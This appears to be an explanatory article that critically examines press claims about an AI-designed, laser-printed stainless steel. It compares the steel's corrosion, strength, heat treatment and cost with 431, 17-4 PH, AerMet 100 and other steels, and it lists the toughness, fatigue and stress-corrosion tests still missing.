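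Judging by these figures, copper does seem to help somehow. A straight line between the corrosion rates of the two versions of 431 gives 0.121 millimetres a year at 0.6% copper, and a curve that falls by a constant percentage for each equal addition of copper gives 0.093. The new steel's rate lies between these two estimates. This is weak evidence, since two points can't show the shape of a curve and the new steel also differs in chromium, carbon and heat treatment.

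In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proposed three explanations for the improvement, none based on expelled chromium. They suggested that copper increases the amount of austenite, which they consider good for the film, and that copper atoms distort the iron crystal in a way that helps the film adhere. Based on earlier work, they also suggested that copper enriches the film itself in chromium. Any of these could operate while carbides are present, so they fit the 2023 observations better than the newer explanation does.

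The researchers report only one value for each steel, with no spread. They also swept the voltage at 10 millivolts a second, about sixty times faster than a common standard rate. The sweep began at −1.5 volts, low enough to produce hydrogen from water and damage the protective film, and passed the corrosion potential of plain 431 only a minute and a half later. A film with so little time to recover protects the steel less than one that has formed over hours or days. The fast sweep also adds a current that charges the surface, perhaps a few tenths of a microampere per square centimetre, which matters more for the better steel.

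### Comparison with 420, 17-4 PH and 316L

Manufactur3D reports that the new steel outperformed standard commercial stainless steels, including 420, but gives no corrosion rates for those steels. The next table compares the new steel with rough values from other laboratories for samples in 3.5% salt water. Results for the same steel can differ tenfold depending on heat treatment, surface finish and sweep speed, so only large differences are meaningful. The middle column shows the pitting resistance equivalent number (PREN), calculated from the steel's chromium, molybdenum and nitrogen content.

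| Steel | PREN | Corrosion current (µA/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | about 13 | a few tenths to several |
| New steel | 15 | about 10 |
| 17-4 PH | about 16 | about 0.1 to 1 |
| 316L | about 24 | about 0.01 to 0.5 |

Taken at face value, the readings make the new steel at least ten times worse than 17-4 PH and no better than 420, which contradicts the reported comparison. This is most likely because the laboratory's method gives high readings. It measured 15.8 microamperes for plain 431, which normally resists corrosion better than 420. The ranking against 420 is therefore believable if the team tested both steels itself, but means very little if it took the value for 420 from another laboratory.

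Even in a fair comparison, resisting rust better than 420 steel would be a modest achievement. 420 is used for cutlery and moulds, has only 12 to 14% chromium and often contains twice as much carbon as the new steel. With more chromium and less carbon, the new steel should resist rust better even if copper has no effect, so the result isn't evidence for the copper explanation.

Other printable steels had already resisted corrosion better than 420. *Corrosion resistance of 13wt.% Cr martensitic stainless steels* reports this for CX, a 3D-printing steel that hardens by forming precipitates, in a comparison with forged or rolled 420. The researchers attributed the difference to CX having almost no chromium-rich carbides or boundaries between martensite and austenite. Shahriari, Samei and colleagues (2022) joined the two steels in a single part and found that the film on the CX side was more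 protective in salt water.

The boundary explanation conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' view that austenite helps resist corrosion. They could both be right, because austenite may carry a good protective film while its edges remain weak spots. The pockets of austenite that help the new steel stretch therefore might not improve its corrosion resistance.

Designers can also avoid the carbide problem by leaving out nearly all the carbon, as in M789, a printable maraging steel with about 12% chromium and 10% nickel. Its makers developed it because conventional maraging steels are strong but often corrode easily, as Lek, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Additive manufacturing of corrosion-resistant maraging steel M789 by directed energy deposition*. The new steel's advantage over M789 is its price, because M789 needs about three times as much nickel.

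### What the pitting number leaves out

PREN estimates how well a steel resists pitting, a form of corrosion that makes small, deep holes in an otherwise intact surface. Engineers developed it mainly for steels made wholly or partly of austenite, such as 316L. Heat treatment leaves nearly all the chromium in these steels dissolved, so their overall composition is a good guide to how much chromium is available for the film.

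That assumption is often wrong for martensitic steels. If carbides took as much chromium as they could from the new steel, its PREN would fall from 15 to 12.7 on average, and to about 10 in the chromium-depleted shells. Nitrogen could raise the PREN, by 1.6 for each 0.1% that dissolved in the steel. In 2023 the laboratory used nitrogen to carry the powder and shield the melt. PREN also doesn't account for copper, which greatly improved the 431 steel.

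For these reasons, PREN isn't reliable enough to rank the new steel against 431 or 17-4 PH, whose values are within two points of its own, but it is still useful for coarser comparisons. Engineers often ask for a PREN of at least 40 for parts that stay in seawater, and 316L, at about 24, can pit there. The uncertainties above are too small to bring the new steel's PREN of 15 near 40.

### How an average rate can hide a pit

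A corrosion rate in millimetres a year is an average over the whole surface. If all the loss behind the average of 0.105 millimetres a year took place on 1% of the surface, holes would deepen there at 10.5 millimetres a year, fast enough to go through a 5-millimetre wall in about six months.

Pits usually start where the film has a weak spot, such as a pore, a speck of manganese sulphide or a zone low in chromium. Chloride from the salt helps break the film there. Inside the pit, dissolved metal reacts with water to make acid, and the positive charge of the metal ions draws in more chloride. The acid and chloride keep the film from growing back. Meanwhile, the large intact surface outside the pit takes up electrons, which drives the attack on the small area inside. A pit can also start a crack if the part is under load.

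The weak spots in printed metal depend on how it was printed. *CorrosionOptiMap links additive manufacturing process parameters to corrosion of stainless steel* uses the settings of an LPBF printer to predict the corrosion rate and, separately, the pitting potential, the voltage at which pits begin to grow steadily. A steel that corrodes slowly on average can still pit easily.

A voltage sweep can reveal the pitting potential, the voltage at which the current rises suddenly and stays high. Zhu and colleagues swept up to +1.0 volt, usually high enough to cause pitting in this kind of steel, but they listed only the corrosion potential, current and rate. The corrosion potential was 0.44 volts higher in the steel with 2.5% copper, which indicates a weaker tendency to start corroding but doesn't show how much further the voltage can rise before pitting begins. For the new steel, the press accounts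 report only the average corrosion rate.

### "Rust-proof" and "never rusts"

The headlines greatly overstate the steel's measured resistance to rust. Edwards (2026), in *Scientists create incredibly strong steel that never rusts*, writes of the rust issue as "the lack of one", and *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* uses both "rust-proof" and "never rusts". Yet the second article gives the corrosion rate as 0.105 millimetres a year. If that rate held for 20 years, a plate 5 millimetres thick and wet on both sides would have only 0.8 millimetres left.

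The actual loss could be smaller, because a film left undisturbed for months may protect better than one tested within minutes. It could be larger where pits form or where salt water repeatedly dries on the surface. On a common textbook scale, a loss of 0.02 to 0.1 millimetres a year counts as excellent and 0.1 to 0.5 as good. The new steel is almost exactly at the boundary between the two.

However, the scale makes this result look better than it is because it covers all kinds of metal. Ordinary carbon steel left in the sea for years loses only about 0.1 millimetres a year or a little more on average, partly because rust and marine growth limit the oxygen that reaches it. Losses are much higher in harsher tests. In *Comparative study on corrosion resistance of carbon steel and ductile iron*, Chen, Wu and colleagues measured about 1.3 millimetres a year for ductile iron over 14 days of repeated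 wetting and drying, and more for carbon steel. The new steel would almost certainly rust more slowly than carbon steel in a side-by-side test, but a rate of 0.105 millimetres a year doesn't prove this without the details of the test.

Both articles suggest marine uses. On the present evidence, a part made from the new steel could probably withstand damp air and occasional salt spray with cleaning and inspection. It would need a coating or other protection for permanent use in seawater, as most steels this strong do.

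## How much the AI improved on earlier steels

The closest comparison is the 431 stainless steel with 2.5% copper that Hongmei Zhu's group developed without machine learning and published in 2024. It was nearly as good as the AI-designed steel, which has about 6% more tensile strength and 13% more yield strength but stretches slightly less and corrodes faster.

### The laboratory's steel from 2024

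The laboratory chose 2.5% copper because it gave the best mechanical properties of the five copper contents it had printed. Zhao and colleagues then chose a tempering temperature of 600°C, based on a computed phase diagram and earlier studies of copper in steel. They tested tempering times of half an hour, one hour and two hours, and one hour gave the highest strength.

The table compares the two steels with standard 431. It lists the recipe for standard 431 as the range its specification allows, and the test results for that steel come from samples another laboratory printed by LDED.

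| | Standard 431 | 431 with 2.5% copper (2024) | New steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (%) | 15–17 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Nickel (%) | 1.25–2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Copper (%) | none specified | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Aluminium (%) | none specified | none | 0.4 |
| Carbon (%) | up to 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Manganese (%) | up to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Silicon (%) | up to 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Heat treatment | 680°C for 2 h, 1,050°C for 45 min, 315°C for 3 h | 600°C for 1 h | 480°C for 6 h |
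| Tensile strength (MPa) | 1,283 ± 16 | 1,611 ± 31 | 1,713 ± 17 |
| Yield strength (MPa) | not given | 1,334 ± 21 | 1,502 ± 33 |
| Elongation (%) | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.3 ± 0.3 | 15.5 ± 0.7 |
| Strength × elongation (GPa%) | 18.6 | 26.3 | 26.6 |

The new steel is close to 431. Its chromium, carbon, manganese and silicon all fall within the standard ranges. It differs only in that it contains copper and aluminium, and its nickel content is 0.7 percentage points above the standard's maximum.

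The gain in yield strength is the most useful. A rod that must carry a load without permanently stretching could have an 11% smaller cross-section if it were made from the new steel instead of the 2024 steel. The gains in both strengths are several times larger than the spread between samples, so chance variation in the tensile tests is unlikely to explain them.

The last row of the table multiplies tensile strength by elongation, which gives a rough idea of how much energy a steel absorbs before it breaks. The two steels are tied on this measure, because they differ by only 1% and the spread in the new steel's elongation alone could shift its result by nearly 5%. The measure is useful only for comparing steels of similar strength, because it also favours soft metals that stretch a long way. Samples of ordinary 316L with a tensile strength of 609 MPa and an elongation of 51% would score 31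 GPa%, well above both.

Even plain 431 can come close to the new steel in tensile strength. Zhao and colleagues cite a hot-forged version that reached 1,645 MPa with 13% elongation. But its yield strength was only 1,080 MPa, and it went through three heat treatments as well as forging.

Press accounts mostly quoted the gains from tempering, which made the new steel about 30% stronger and doubled its elongation, whereas the 2024 steel became 19% stronger and stretched 38% further. But straight from the printer, the new steel stretched by just under 8%, against 11.8% for the older one, so much of the doubling made up for a lower starting point.

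The 2024 steel still has a shorter heat treatment, one hour instead of six, and it seems to corrode much more slowly. But its treatment has to be timed precisely, because a second hour at 600°C cut the tensile strength from 1,611 to 1,371 MPa. Particles grow much more slowly at 480°C, so an extra hour at that temperature should matter less.

### A doubt about how far the samples stretched

The reported elongations of both steels may be too high, because the oddly low stiffness in the 2024 tests suggests that the strain readings included movement of the testing machine. An extensometer avoids this error by tracking two marks on the sample itself. Zhao and colleagues report their testing machine and its pulling speed, 0.2 millimetres a minute, but don't mention an extensometer.

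The materials database Matmatch lists a stiffness of 190 to 210 gigapascals (GPa, thousands of megapascals) for 17-4 PH stainless steel, but the 2024 curves imply 36 to 56 GPa. To explain their low readings, Zhao and colleagues cite values of 40 to 90 GPa for austenite and 20 to 50 GPa for martensite. These values appear to come from a study of nickel-titanium, a shape-memory alloy that also forms austenite and martensite but is far less stiff than steel.

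The size of the error follows from the two stiffnesses:

extra strain = σ × (1 / *E*ₘ − 1 / *E*ₛ)

Here σ is the stress on the sample, *E*ₘ is the measured stiffness and *E*ₛ is the real stiffness of steel, about 200,000 MPa. For the 2024 steel after one hour of tempering, σ is at most 1,611 MPa and *E*ₘ is 56,400 MPa, so the extra strain is about 2.1 percentage points. Subtracting it would reduce the steel's elongation from 16.3% to 14.2%. For the untempered samples, the same calculation gives 8.7% instead of 11.8%.

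If the team measured the new steel in the same way and got a similar stiffness, its true elongation would be about 13.3%. The products of strength and elongation would then fall to 22.8 GPa% for the new steel and 23.0 GPa% for the old one, which are still nearly equal. These corrections are slightly too large because the stress drops between the start of necking and the break. They don't apply if the team measured elongation by fitting the broken halves together.

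The untempered samples seemed much less stiff than the tempered ones. A flexible testing machine can't fully explain this, because it would add the same stretch to every sample of the same size at a given load. The untempered samples may also have slipped in the grips.

The strength measurements are more reliable than the elongation. Tensile strength comes from the highest force, which the machine records separately from strain. Yield strength depends on strain, but testers find it by drawing a line parallel to the straight first part of the stress-strain curve. If the machine bends like a spring, the line tilts with the curve and still meets it at nearly the same stress. The doubt therefore matters most when comparing the new steel's elongation with results from laboratories that used an extensometer.

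### Recipe or heat treatment?

Between 2024 and 2026, the laboratory changed both the recipe and the tempering, so the difference of 102 MPa in tensile strength could come from either. Tensile tests of the old recipe tempered for six hours at 480°C and the new recipe tempered for one hour at 600°C would separate the two effects, but those results are missing.

The tempering could plausibly account for most of the gain. Conventional 17-4 PH also gets its strength from copper particles in martensite, and Matmatch lists its tensile strength as 1,310 MPa after hardening at 482°C and 1,170 MPa after the standard treatment at 496°C. These are specification minimums, and typical bars are somewhat stronger, but the 140 MPa drop is larger than the difference between the two Hengyang steels.

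Zhao and colleagues chose 600°C partly because earlier work found that copper particles form fastest near that temperature, but the fastest treatment doesn't necessarily give the most strength. The 2024 recipe could form copper particles of about 5 nanometres in six hours at 480°C, well within the size range that strengthens steel. This figure comes from the same diffusion estimate that gives particles of about 3 nanometres in the new steel.

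Printing conditions can also affect a steel's strength and ductility. In *Programmable mechanical properties of additively manufactured novel steel*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) used LDED to print a single alloy in four ways. The alloy, from Singapore's state research agency A*STAR, contained iron, nickel, titanium and aluminium. Pausing for 100 seconds between layers to let the metal cool gave a tensile strength of about 1,540 MPa and an elongation of 8.1%. Printing without pauses on a plate heated to 200°C gave a strength of 1,240 MPa and an elongation of 19.3%.

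The heated plate kept the metal above 182°C, the temperature at which this steel starts to form martensite, so the martensite formed only after printing. The resulting change of 300 MPa is three times the difference between the two Hengyang steels. A*STAR had designed its steel to respond strongly to heat during printing, and most commercial metals respond much less. Still, no one can credit the entire gain to the recipe and the tempering unless the laser settings for the 2024 and 2026 steels match.

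### What the AI itself contributed

The 2024 steel was probably in the training data, because the data reportedly come from LDED and the Hengyang group had its own LDED results for 431 at several copper contents and tempering times.

If the models were trained on those results, their training data already included a steel within 6% of the final tensile strength. In that case, the search made only a small change to a good recipe, which is a sensible but fairly easy use of machine learning. If the team left its own steels out of the data, finding a recipe so close to 431 would be more impressive, although the people who set the limits of the search still knew how their earlier steels performed.

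The 2024 steel took modest human effort: researchers tested five copper contents, then three tempering times. By that rough standard, the AI saved some laboratory work if its recipe was the first one the team printed and it beat the best of the about eight earlier attempts. The team makes a stronger claim, quoted in *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel*, that the strategy has "dramatically accelerated the discovery process". To support this, the team would need to count the recipes it printed and the weeks it spent, including the time to collect the data and build the models, and compare those figures with the same ones for another method.

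A fair test of the AI would give an experienced metallurgist, the machine-learning system and a simple search the same published data, permitted elements and goals. The simple search could pick recipes at random within sensible limits, or change one element at a time. Each would choose, say, ten combinations of recipe and treatment, and one laboratory would print and test all 30 without knowing who had chosen which. The AI's contribution would be the margin by which its best steel beat the best steel from the other two sets.

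A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trials, because a method with more attempts has more chances of a lucky result. Suppose that recipes picked at random within sensible limits had an average tensile strength of 1,550 MPa and a standard deviation of 100 MPa (both figures are invented). The best of ten such recipes would typically reach about 1,700 MPa. A single AI recipe at 1,713 MPa would then be a good result for one attempt, but hardly better than the best of ten random ones. Repeating the comparison with other kinds of steel would show whether the winning method was consistently better.

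The comparison should also include ordinary calculation. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* cites a 2020 project as an early example of machine learning in this field, in which the US Air Force and Texas A&M University printed steel with a tensile strength of up to 1,400 MPa. But the article says the researchers optimized their laser settings with the Eagar–Tsai model, a formula from welding physics that gives the temperature around a moving heat source.

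### Other printed steels and their heat treatments

Some steels designed without AI are stronger than the new one. The best-known printable example is 18Ni-300, the standard maraging steel. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine Learning Customized Novel Material for Energy-Efficient 4D Printing* that printed samples can reach a strength of 2,200 MPa after heat treatment, but generally stretch by less than 5.6% before they break. The new steel is more than a fifth weaker than that, but it stretches nearly three times as far.

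A single short heat treatment is not new in itself, because 18Ni-300 doesn't always need more than one. Tan and colleagues heated their printed 18Ni-300 samples once, at 490°C for four hours. The criticism in the journal's release, that existing steels need several rounds of heat treatment, fits other steels better, such as 410 stainless. Kang and colleagues held printed 410 at 980°C for three hours and then tempered it for another five.

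Forged AerMet 100, the aircraft steel, is about 14% stronger than the new steel and stretches almost as far. It typically has a tensile strength of about 1,950 MPa, a yield strength of about 1,700 MPa and an elongation of about 14%. But it isn't stainless, and it is usually heated to about 885°C, chilled to about −73°C and then tempered at 482°C for five hours. *Influence of isothermal tempering on microstructures and hydrogen-environmentally embrittlement susceptibility* reports tempering printed AerMet 100 at 482°C too.

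The new steel's tensile strength is 31% above the minimum for conventional 17-4 PH in its strongest standard condition, and its yield strength is 28% above the minimum. But printed 17-4 PH has also improved without AI. In 2022, researchers at NIST, the US institute for measurement and standards, and two partner institutions used intense X-rays from a particle accelerator to track how the steel's crystals changed from moment to moment during printing. They then adjusted the recipe until the metal formed only martensite. The printed steel matched the strength of the conventional version. With some recipes, the strengthening particles formed during printing, which could make the later heat treatment unnecessary.

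A*STAR's steel is the most useful comparison among AI-designed steels because its designers used machine learning differently. Tan and colleagues used thermodynamic software to calculate which substances would form in many random mixtures of iron, nickel, titanium and aluminium, then trained a random forest to reproduce the results quickly. Its predictions matched the software's with an *R*² above 0.99. They didn't use tensile tests to train their models.

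The researchers then searched for recipes with as much of the strengthening compound Ni₃Ti, and as little of an unwanted compound, as possible. They limited nickel to 18–21%, titanium to 5–10% and aluminium to 1–5%. After simulating how fast particles would form in the best candidates, they chose Fe-20.8Ni-6.2Ti-1.7Al. Its nickel content is just below their upper limit, so their choice of limit also influenced the recipe.

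The purpose was to avoid using a furnace, and A*STAR's *Green steel cuts carbon emissions* presents the energy saved as a main benefit. Reheating from later layers was supposed to form the particles, but this worked only in part. Tan and colleagues found particles in the dark bands, which made up about 38% of the metal, and none in the light bands between them. Even so, their steel had a tensile strength of 1,538 MPa straight from the printer. The new steel had roughly 1,320 MPa at that stage and needed six hours in a furnace to exceed the earlier steel's strength.

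| Steel | AI in the design | Treatment after printing or forging | Tensile strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New steel | yes | 480°C for 6 h | 1,713 | 15.5 |
| 431 with 2.5% copper | no | 600°C for 1 h | 1,611 | 16.3 |
| 18Ni-300, printed | no | about 490°C for several hours | up to 2,200 | generally under 5.6 |
| AerMet 100, forged | no | three steps, ending at 482°C | about 1,950 | about 14 |
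| 17-4 PH, conventional | no | final hardening at 482°C | at least 1,310 | 5–10 |
| A*STAR, pauses between layers | yes | none | 1,538 | 8.1 before necking |
| A*STAR, heated plate | yes | none | 1,240 | 19.3 |

The 8.1% elongation reported for A*STAR's steel is uniform elongation, the stretch before necking begins. The new steel's 15.5% is total elongation, measured up to the break, so the two figures don't show that it stretches twice as far. Tan and colleagues also measured strain on the sample itself, with a video extensometer. Yield strength is a fairer comparison, and the new steel's is much higher, at 1,502 MPa against 966 MPa.

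The new steel has a better combination of strength and elongation than most of the steels in the table, but its lead over the laboratory's own 2024 steel is too small to measure. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* reports that the new steel's results are superior to those of other printed steels in its class, but 18Ni-300 has a higher tensile strength.

Similar steels have also been developed outside Hengyang. *Heat Treatment of Corrosion Resistant Steel for Water Propellers* describes 06Cr15Ni4CuMo, a steel with about 15% chromium, 4% nickel and some copper and molybdenum, which the researchers printed from metal powder with a laser. Straight from the printer, it was much stronger than cast steel of similar composition but less tough and less able to stretch. Heat treatment raised its toughness and elongation and lowered its strength, so that all three matched the casting. The new steel has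 an advantage over 06Cr15Ni4CuMo because it gained both strength and elongation when tempered. The new steel also has more than twice as much carbon, and it contains aluminium that can form particles with nickel.

### What the elements cost

The table estimates the cost of the elements in each steel from approximate average 2024 prices. In dollars per kilogram, nickel was 17, cobalt 26, molybdenum 47, copper 9, titanium 10 and niobium 45. Chromium, which steelmakers buy as an alloy with iron, was about 3, and aluminium, manganese and silicon were each between 2 and 2.50. Iron is too cheap to affect the estimates much.

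| Steel | Chromium | Nickel | Cobalt | Molybdenum | Other | Total ($ per kg of steel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New steel | 0.45 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| 431 with 2.5% copper | 0.50 | 0.46 | – | – | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| 17-4 PH | 0.48 | 0.68 | – | – | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| A*STAR's steel | – | 3.54 | – | – | 0.66 | 4.20 |
| AerMet 100 | 0.09 | 1.87 | 3.38 | 0.56 | – | 5.90 |
| 18Ni-300 | – | 3.11 | 2.37 | 2.30 | 0.08 | 7.86 |

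The saving over the cobalt steels is large and has probably grown. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, restricted exports in 2025, and by the end of that year cobalt's price was roughly double its 2024 average. At that price, the elements in 18Ni-300 would cost about $10.20 per kilogram and those in AerMet 100 about $9.30, while the new steel's cost would stay the same.

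The new recipe costs 14 cents a kilogram less than the 2024 steel, mostly because it contains less copper. Steel powder for printing usually sells for tens of dollars a kilogram, so the saving would be less than 1% of the price, and the cost of five extra hours in a furnace could cancel it out.

The new steel's powder may cost more than the powder Zhao and colleagues used. They mixed commercial 431 powder with copper powder from the same supplier in Changsha, and another laboratory could buy both and do the same. The new recipe doesn't match any standard grade, so a supplier would probably have to melt and atomize a special batch, which is expensive in small quantities. That extra cost would shrink if the steel went into regular production. Its raw elements would cost nearly $7 a kilogram less than those of 18Ni-300, but the 2024 steel had already achieved 98% of that saving.

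## Tests the steel must pass before it is used in parts

Press accounts of the new steel give its tensile strength, yield strength, elongation and average corrosion rate, and include pictures of broken samples. They give no results for toughness, fatigue or cracking in salt water, and they don't compare samples cut in different directions, though the team may have run some of these tests. An engineer could not set a safe load for a landing gear or a propeller from the published figures. *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted. This One Was Designed with AI* describes the steel as still at the research stage and needing more work before anyone makes real parts from it.

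### Toughness

The most important missing measurement is toughness, a metal's resistance to the growth of a crack. Elongation is a poor substitute because a tensile test slowly pulls a smooth sample, which can stretch along much of its length. At the tip of a crack, only a tiny zone can stretch, and the stiff metal around it keeps it from narrowing. This raises the stress there and makes the metal more likely to split than to flow. Low temperatures and sudden loads make splitting even more likely, especially in martensite.

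The quickest check is the Charpy impact test. A pendulum breaks a notched bar 10 millimetres square, and the tester calculates the energy absorbed from how far the pendulum swings up afterwards. The result is useful for comparing steels but can't be used directly to calculate a safe load. For that, engineers need the fracture toughness, *K*, which they measure by growing a fine crack in a sample and then pulling it open until it runs. For a shallow crack of depth *a* at the edge of a part under stress σ:

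*K* = 1.12 σ√(π*a*)

The part breaks when *K* reaches the metal's fracture toughness. The table shows the crack depth at which this happens under a stress of 1,000 MPa, two thirds of the new steel's yield strength. The toughness values are illustrative.

| Fracture toughness (MPa√m) | Crack depth at which the part breaks (mm) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

An inspector has a good chance of finding a crack 2.5 millimetres deep but could easily miss one 0.16 millimetres deep. Forged AerMet 100 typically has a fracture toughness above 100 MPa√m, which is a large part of its appeal for landing gear. Until someone measures the new steel's fracture toughness, its lower price is little reason to choose it over AerMet 100 for that use.

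The best warning comes from 06Cr15Ni4CuMo, the propeller steel in *Heat Treatment of Corrosion Resistant Steel for Water Propellers*, which has about as much chromium and nickel as the AI-designed steel. The researchers ran impact tests on their printed samples at −10°C. Their table appears to swap the headings for yield and tensile strength, so the table below lists the higher figures as tensile strength.

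| Condition | Tensile strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) | Impact energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification for this steel | at least 790 | at least 19 | at least 40 |
| As printed | 1,088 | 8 | 17 |
| 750°C for 2 h | 1,114 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 650°C for 2 h | 863 | 15 | 39 |
| 650°C for 4 h | 892 | 12 | 29 |
| 620°C for 2 h | 816 | 16 | 42 |
| 620°C for 2 h, twice | 804 | 19 | 42 |

Straight from the printer, the steel absorbed less than half the required energy. Two rounds of heat treatment at 620°C brought it up to the specification but reduced its strength by a quarter. The laser settings differ between some rows, so heat treatment may not account for every difference.

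The same treatment would probably ruin the new steel's strength. The laboratory's 2024 steel lost 240 MPa in its second hour at 600°C, and the new steel also relies on particles that grow too large if overheated. The new steel stretches by 15.5%, but it may not be tough. Impact energy rose with elongation in the propeller steel, but that steel was only about half as strong when it stretched that far, and toughness usually falls as strength rises.

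Tempering time also affects how printed steel responds to impact. In *Dynamic Mechanical Response and Deformation Mechanism of Laser-Directed Energy Deposited AerMet100*, Wang, Ran and colleagues sent a shock wave through small samples of printed steel held between two long bars. Tempering at 482°C let the samples deform faster before they fractured. As tempering time increased from two to ten hours, the stress they withstood fell from 2,806 to 2,475 MPa, and five hours gave the best balance of strength and energy absorbed. The published results for the new steel cover only samples tempered for six hours and pulled slowly.

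### Brittleness near 475°C

One reason to test the new steel's toughness is that it is tempered near 475°C, where iron and chromium can separate into tiny regions and make the metal brittle. In hardness measurements from the 1960s on iron with 4% aluminium, the separation began somewhere between 10 and 15% chromium. The new steel has far less aluminium and 15% chromium, though carbides may tie up some of the chromium.

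Six hours may be too short for serious damage. Chromium atoms can travel far enough in that time to form such regions, but the process is slow in a steel just above the limit, because separating lowers its energy only slightly. Soft stainless steels with somewhat more chromium often take tens or hundreds of hours to become badly brittle.

Heating a steel with about 16% chromium near 475°C doesn't necessarily make it useless. Manufacturers routinely harden 17-4 PH, which has about that much chromium, at about 482°C. Liew (2024) describes it as one of the most widely used stainless steels of its type, and it is used in airliners, cargo ships and nuclear power plants, according to CleanTechnica's *How to 3D-Print One of the Strongest Stainless Steels* (2022).

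However, 17-4 PH usually spends one hour at that temperature instead of six, and it contains less than half as much carbon as the new steel. This treatment also leaves 17-4 PH at its least tough, with typical impact energies of around 20 to 30 joules, compared with 60 or more after four hours at about 620°C. Designers who need toughness often choose the hotter treatment and accept a weaker steel. The new steel is closer in composition to 431, which suppliers advise against tempering near 480°C partly because it loses toughness.

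A simple experiment would be to temper notched bars at 480°C for one, six, 24 and 100 hours, then break them at several temperatures. If the energy needed to break them fell sharply soon after six hours, small errors in the furnace could produce brittle parts. Parts for power plants would need much longer tests, because chromium can go on separating for thousands of hours at 300 to 400°C. Makers of 17-4 PH generally advise against long service above about 300°C for this reason.

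### Fatigue and printing defects

Most moving parts that break in service fail from fatigue, meaning they break after many loads that were each too small to break them. A crack starts at a weak spot and grows a little with each load until the part snaps. In very strong steels, the weak spot is often a pore or a speck of oxide.

The Japanese engineer Yukitaka Murakami found a simple formula for the stress that a metal with a small surface defect can withstand for about ten million cycles:

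σ = 1.43 (*HV* + 120) / (√*area*)^(1/6)

*HV* is the Vickers hardness, and √*area*, in micrometres, is the square root of the defect's area viewed along the direction of the load. The formula applies when the load alternates equally between pulling and pushing. A steel as strong as the new one should have a hardness of about 500. The table compares it with a soft steel of hardness 200.

| √*area* of the defect (µm) | Limit at hardness 500 (MPa) | Limit at hardness 200 (MPa) |
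|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 310 |
| 50 | 460 | 240 |
| 200 | 370 | 190 |

With a 50-micrometre pore at the surface, the new steel's estimated fatigue limit is less than a third of its yield strength. The hard steel is 2.5 times as hard as the soft one but withstands only 1.9 times the stress under repeated loads, so part of the benefit of a stronger recipe is lost. Machining the rough surface of an LDED part helps, but it can also expose pores that were less harmful inside the part.

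Porosity varies widely between laboratories. The propeller steel contained up to 2% pores by volume. Kang and colleagues tested 36 combinations of settings for 410 stainless steel and reached a density above 99.9%. Density doesn't measure the size of the largest pore, however, which matters most for fatigue. *An Interpretable AI Model Can Now Predict How Defects in Metal 3D* (2026) describes a model from the Korea Institute of Materials Science and a Max Planck institute that links mechanical failure to the shape, size and distribution of pores as well as their total volume.

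Oxide specks are a separate problem. *Achieving High-Performance Laser-Directed Energy Deposited Fe–Cr–Ni–Co–Mo Maraging Stainless Steel* treats removing oxygen as an important way to improve printed steel. The aluminium and silicon in the new steel take up oxygen, but the oxides they form can stay in the metal as hard specks.

Manufacturers can close many internal pores by squeezing a part with hot gas, typically at more than 1,000°C. For the new steel, this would erase much of the structure created by printing and add an expensive step before tempering. Fatigue tests on steel that still has its pores would show whether that step is necessary.

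### Build direction, residual stress and large parts

Printed metal can be weaker in one direction than another. Gaps between layers tend to be flat, so a load that pulls the layers apart opens the gaps more easily than a load that runs along the layers. Crystals also tend to grow in the direction of heat flow.

Heat treatment doesn't reliably remove the difference. Kang and colleagues found that the hardness of printed 410 varied with direction, both before heat treatment and after tempering at 250°C. The difference disappeared in samples tempered at 600 or 750°C, but all the heat-treated samples had first spent three hours at 980°C. By contrast, *Laser Powder Directed Energy Deposition of Steels for Nuclear Applications* (Meher, Mahmud and van Rooyen, 2025) reports a direction-dependent strength loss of 25 to 30% in tempered samples. A loss of 25% would reduce the new steel's strength to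 about 1,285 MPa. The team therefore needs to test samples cut along the layers, across them and at an angle.

Residual stress is stress that stays in a part when nothing is pulling on it. It builds up because each new track of metal shrinks as it cools while the solid metal below holds it in place. The metal expands when it changes to martensite, which cancels some of this stress, but further cooling adds tension again. Martensite is estimated to start forming in the new steel at about 200°C, based on a rough formula. If that is right, fully restrained metal could gain about 400 MPa of tension as it cools from there to room temperature.

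Kang and colleagues inferred residual stress from broad X-ray peaks, which sharpened after tempering at 600°C. Broad peaks mainly reveal strains that vary over tiny distances, so they are weak evidence about the stresses over longer distances that bend or crack a part. Cutting a printed block and measuring how it springs apart would test for those stresses more directly.

A large part may be most likely to crack between printing and tempering, when the new steel stretches by less than 8% before it breaks. The propeller project is encouraging because its finished propeller weighed 105 kilograms, but its steel contained at most 0.06% carbon. The new steel has more than twice as much, which makes fresh martensite harder and more prone to cracking. A thick trial part with sharp inside corners would test this risk better than another small block.

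### Hydrogen and stress corrosion cracking

In corrosive conditions, very strong steels can crack under a steady load that they would carry indefinitely in dry air. This is called stress corrosion cracking, because corrosion and tension together drive the crack forward. Hydrogen is often involved. When steel corrodes in water, some hydrogen atoms enter the metal, collect near the tip of a crack and make the metal there easier to split. Engineers usually take precautions against hydrogen in steels stronger than about 1,000 to 1,200 MPa, and the new steel is well above that range at 1,713 MPa.

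The average corrosion rate doesn't measure this risk, because a crack can go through a part that has lost almost no metal. If salt water lowered the stress intensity needed for crack growth from 100 to 25 MPa√m, the critical crack depth at a stress of 1,000 MPa would fall from 2.5 to 0.16 millimetres.

Aircraft engineers already face this problem with AerMet 100, and *Influence of isothermal tempering on microstructures and hydrogen-environmentally embrittlement susceptibility* treats adjusting the tempering time as an important way to improve resistance to hydrogen. NASA rates 17-4 PH as highly resistant to stress corrosion cracking only when hardened at 538°C or above. The 482°C treatment is below that threshold, so 17-4 PH is less reassuring on stress corrosion cracking than on brittleness.

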